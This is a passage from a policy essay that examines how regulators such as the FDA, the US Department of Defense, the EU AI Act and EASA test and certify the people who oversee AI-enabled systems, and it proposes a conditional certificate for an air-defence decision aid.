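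The FDA's guidance doesn't set a pass rate. Manufacturers have to judge whether each error reveals a problem that a better design, label or training could reduce. Fifteen people are enough for that purpose, since groups of that size found at least 90% of a product's usability problems in research that the FDA cites. But 15 people are too few to show that errors are rare, because even if all of them perform a task correctly, up to 18% of users could still get it wrong, at 95% confidence.

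The delay between training and the test may be an hour or a few days, so the test can't show what happens after months of use. Budzyń and colleagues found the fall in doctors' unaided detection of adenomas only by comparing records from before and after clinics introduced AI. The FDA also doesn't license the doctors who use a device or retest them on it. A hospital that wanted something like an airline's recurrent check would have to organise it itself.

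The FDA has a more developed way of handling software updates. A manufacturer of an AI-enabled device can submit a "predetermined change control plan", which describes future changes, how the company will test them and what their effects might be. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. A similar plan for a human-machine team could specify which updates need only automated tests and which need new trials with operators.

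### What the Pentagon asks for

The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), sets the rules for operational tests of AI-enabled military systems. It requires test agencies to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, "including when the system exits the expected performance envelope", and whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm to the mission. These requirements cover much of what prediction tests, boundary awareness tests and takeover trials measure.

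The manual sets no measure or pass mark for any of them. If operators foresee 60% of a system's failures, a tester can report the figure but has no basis in the manual for judging whether it is acceptable. CDAO's recommended measures would help the tester choose what to record, but they don't set a threshold either. The manual also tells testers to evaluate "the existence of confidence" between user and system. An overconfident crew would do well on that item, so testers should interpret "confidence" as calibrated trust.

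On certification, the manual says only that the program manager, the official in charge of buying the system, must complete whatever certifications other Pentagon instructions require. It creates no certificate for the human-machine team.

Its procedures also exclude reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and generative AI, until test methods for them mature. The procedures therefore cover an image classifier trained on labelled examples but not a language model that drafts battle plans. Test plans must nevertheless account for "hallucinations", the false or nonsensical output for which generative AI is known. The exclusion doesn't prohibit the military from using these systems, but it leaves their testers without an agreed procedure.

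*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), the Department of Defense's governing policy for these weapons, requires the armed services to certify that operators "have been trained" to use appropriate human judgement and follow the law of war. The services must also review the training periodically to ensure that operators and commanders understand what the system's autonomy can and can't do in realistic conditions. Attendance records could satisfy the certification requirement, but only a test could show whether operators have gained that understanding, and the directive doesn't prescribe one.

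The directive requires more before the military fields certain autonomous weapons that can select and engage targets without further human action. Three senior officials must verify that the interface, procedures and training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate human judgement. A later version needs a new review if its algorithms, mission, targets or operating environment differ substantially. The directive also orders work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for the autonomy, but not on equivalent thresholds for the operators.

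Many systems are exempt from this senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Weapons that defend bases against sudden or massed attacks under an operator's supervision are also exempt if they target objects rather than people. That exemption probably covers Patriot's automatic mode. Exempt weapons still need testing and their operators need certified training, but the three officials don't have to verify that the two work together. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in urgent cases.

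This policy may change soon. According to *Defining Autonomy*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, but there appears to be no public report that the Pentagon has issued a new version. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that chooses targets for other weapons. This would bring more command software, and the people who supervise it, under the directive.

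Senator Ruben Gallego has raised the opposite concern, that a rapid revision could weaken existing safeguards. In a letter to the Secretary of Defense, Gallego (2026) asked what would reduce the risks if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited operators' ability to exercise judgement. Congress may also put part of the policy into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would require "appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive already uses that phrase, but its glossary doesn't define it, so testers have no specified level to measure against.

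Two Department of Defense guidebooks from 2025 offer non-binding advice on developmental testing. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* describes the department's models and measures of human-autonomy teaming as "not yet comprehensive or mature", but still recommends "task-based certifications". It doesn't cover decision aids that take no physical action, so its advice would not apply to a model that only recommends courses of action. The department's guidebook on AI-enabled systems covers such aids, but leaves the testing of generative AI to later editions.

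A newer rule covers coding agents. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that, since 8 September 2026, a person has had to review and approve every AI-generated change to safety-critical or security-critical functions. Teams must also record the models and versions they used, which could help testers trace a missed mistake to a particular version. But the reported requirements don't include a check on how many mistakes reviewers catch, so a programme could meet the rule with reviewers who approve almost everything. In Anthropic's experiment, only 13.6% of testers refused a clearly dangerous command.

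### What European rules ask for

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility between the company that provides a high-risk AI system and the organisation that uses it. High-risk systems include those that sort job applications, assess creditworthiness or serve as safety components in certain products. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that the people who oversee it can understand its capacities and limitations, detect anomalies, interpret its output and override or stop it. The design must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

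Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority". Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 specifies how to measure competence or understanding, or what score is sufficient. European technical standards are supposed to supply more detail. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Compliance is easy to check, but two reviewers who both trust the system too much could confirm the same error.

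These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them (The National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The Act does not cover systems that serve only military purposes.

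For most of the listed uses, the provider assesses its own system. When an independent body assesses the system, its certificate lasts at most four or five years, depending on the type of system. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. The Act has no equivalent expiry dates or retesting requirements for the person who oversees the system.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) regulates civil aviation. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning separates AI that assists people from AI that forms a team with them. It divides teamwork into cooperation, in which the AI does its assigned part of the work, and collaboration, in which people and AI solve a problem jointly and can change who does what. More demanding forms of teamwork have more design objectives, such as helping the user maintain situation awareness. The paper doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which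 leaves some of the same gap that the Pentagon left.

In November 2025 EASA published a formal proposal on the trustworthiness of aviation AI, with comments open until February 2026. The proposal covers human factors. Like the concept paper, it mostly sets objectives for the applicant's design, leaving the applicant and the authority to agree on what would count as convincing evidence of good teamwork.

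### The case against certification, and the replies

Brookings' *The testing and explainability challenge facing human-machine teaming* explains why approval is difficult. Nobody can test every situation a team may face, people's performance is expensive to measure, and a system that learns may make earlier tests irrelevant. There is also no agreement on how much testing is enough.

The authority can deal with the untested situations most easily by limiting the certificate to conditions that testers have examined. Brookings gives the example of a machine that is 90% accurate overall but fails every time in poor visibility. If it fails only in poor visibility, those conditions made up 10% of the tests. A unit that works in poor visibility half the time would see the machine fail on half its tasks. A certificate for clear weather only would avoid this, provided that someone can tell when the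 weather is no longer clear enough.

Bounded use deals well with known weaknesses but poorly with unknown ones. Software can easily disable a target-recognition model when the camera angle drops below 20 degrees. It can't as easily detect that an enemy has started using a new kind of decoy, because nobody knew to include such decoys in the limits.

Statistical evidence covers part of what remains. By drawing cases at random from real use, testers can estimate how often failures get past operators, including failures of kinds nobody has listed. If they find no harmful uncaught error in 3,000 independent cases, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. The estimate stops being valid when conditions change, and an enemy will try to change them. Sampling is also impractical for very rare disasters. Aviation authorities expect catastrophic equipment failures to occur no more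 than about once in a billion flight hours, and demonstrating that rate by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure.

Because operators differ, certification needs evidence about both the group and each individual. Testing a large enough random sample of operators can show how often the unit as a whole misses failures, but it gives little information about any one operator. Testing each person also has limits, because an operator who catches 15 staged failures out of 15 could still miss up to 18% of failures, the same bound as for the 15 users of a medical device. An authority could certify the group's miss rate and require each operator to pass a shorter test of the necessary knowledge and skills. The shorter test would screen out people who plainly can't do the job, but it wouldn't establish anyone's personal miss rate.

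Expiry dates are a good way to handle changes in skill if the renewal test measures the skill that might decline. An operator who renews by completing more cases with the AI's help could keep a certificate for years while losing the ability to work alone. The renewal interval should also be based on data. Suppose operators catch 97% of staged failures when they qualify, 96% after three months and 90% after six (invented figures). If the requirement is 95%, the evidence supports renewal every three months but not every six.

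A certificate that names the system's version can lapse when the system changes, until someone has checked the update. The check can be short if the update introduces few new errors in the cases where operators relied on the old version. This works for software that the owner controls, but not if a supplier can change a hosted model without notice or the system keeps learning in service. An authority should refuse to certify a team that uses such a system unless the supplier agrees to freeze versions, or software limits what the system can do between tests.

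Even if a version is frozen for testing, developers may replace it before a long trial ends. Retesting after updates is therefore practical only if updates are infrequent or most of them leave the operator's job unchanged.

None of these replies settles what counts as safe enough. Testers can estimate that operators accept 4% of wrong recommendations, but someone has to decide whether 4% is tolerable. One option is to require that the team cause no more serious errors than the existing way of doing the job. That threshold is usable where there are good records of the existing method, but it is a poor one if that method is too dangerous. Patriot's record in 2003, for example, would be a poor baseline.

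Operators may also take a certificate as a reason to check the aid less carefully. Testers can look for this effect by telling half the participants that an authority has approved the aid and comparing how many wrong recommendations each half accepts. If being told makes a difference, the certified miss rate should come from the group that was told, because that group is more like operators in service.

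### What a conditional certificate would have to state

An authority could defend a certificate for a stated combination, with limits, an expiry date and a record of the evidence. For the air-defence aid, it might contain these invented entries:

| Item | What the certificate states |
|---|---|
| Equipment | Aid version 2.4 with the standard console and default settings |
| Use | Recommendations on unidentified aircraft around one base, with an operator making every decision to engage |
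| Limits | No more than 90 tracks an hour; identification equipment working |
| Operators | Members of the unit who have passed the prediction, takeover and unaided tests |
| Training | Course edition 3, including returning friendly aircraft with silent transponders |
| Evidence | 20 operators caught all 300 staged failures, which supports a miss rate below 4% if the within-person correlation is 0.2 |
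| Weakest result | For an operator's first staged failure, the evidence supports only a miss rate below 14% |
| Not tested | Jamming, shifts longer than four hours, operators from other units |
| Monitoring | Monthly independent review of a random sample of recommendations, accepted and rejected |
| Renewal | Operators retest every three months; the authority reviews the whole certificate after a year |
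| Suspension | Any update until someone has checked it, any wrongful engagement, or a miss rate above 4% in routine tests |
| Responsibility | The commander enforces the limits; the programme office reports updates |

The weakest result and the untested conditions need as much prominence as the headline figure. A commander who reads only "below 4%" might use the aid during jamming, even though nobody has measured how operators perform with it then. The certificate also has to specify a fallback for when conditions fall outside its limits. If traffic rises to 120 tracks an hour, for example, the unit might add a second operator or switch the aid off. Operators should have practised the fallback beforehand.

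The Pentagon already uses some of these ideas for equipment. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memorandum of 28 September 2026 on defences against drones. When tests indicate low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals while longer-term paperwork continues. The military services may not repeat a weapons safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk.

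For a human-machine team, a change in the people would have to count as a material change. The memorandum tells each service to use another's test results and approved configurations, which saves time when the equipment is the same. But a miss rate measured with experienced operators in one service may not hold for newly trained operators in another. The second service could accept the first one's equipment tests and still run a short trial with its own crews.
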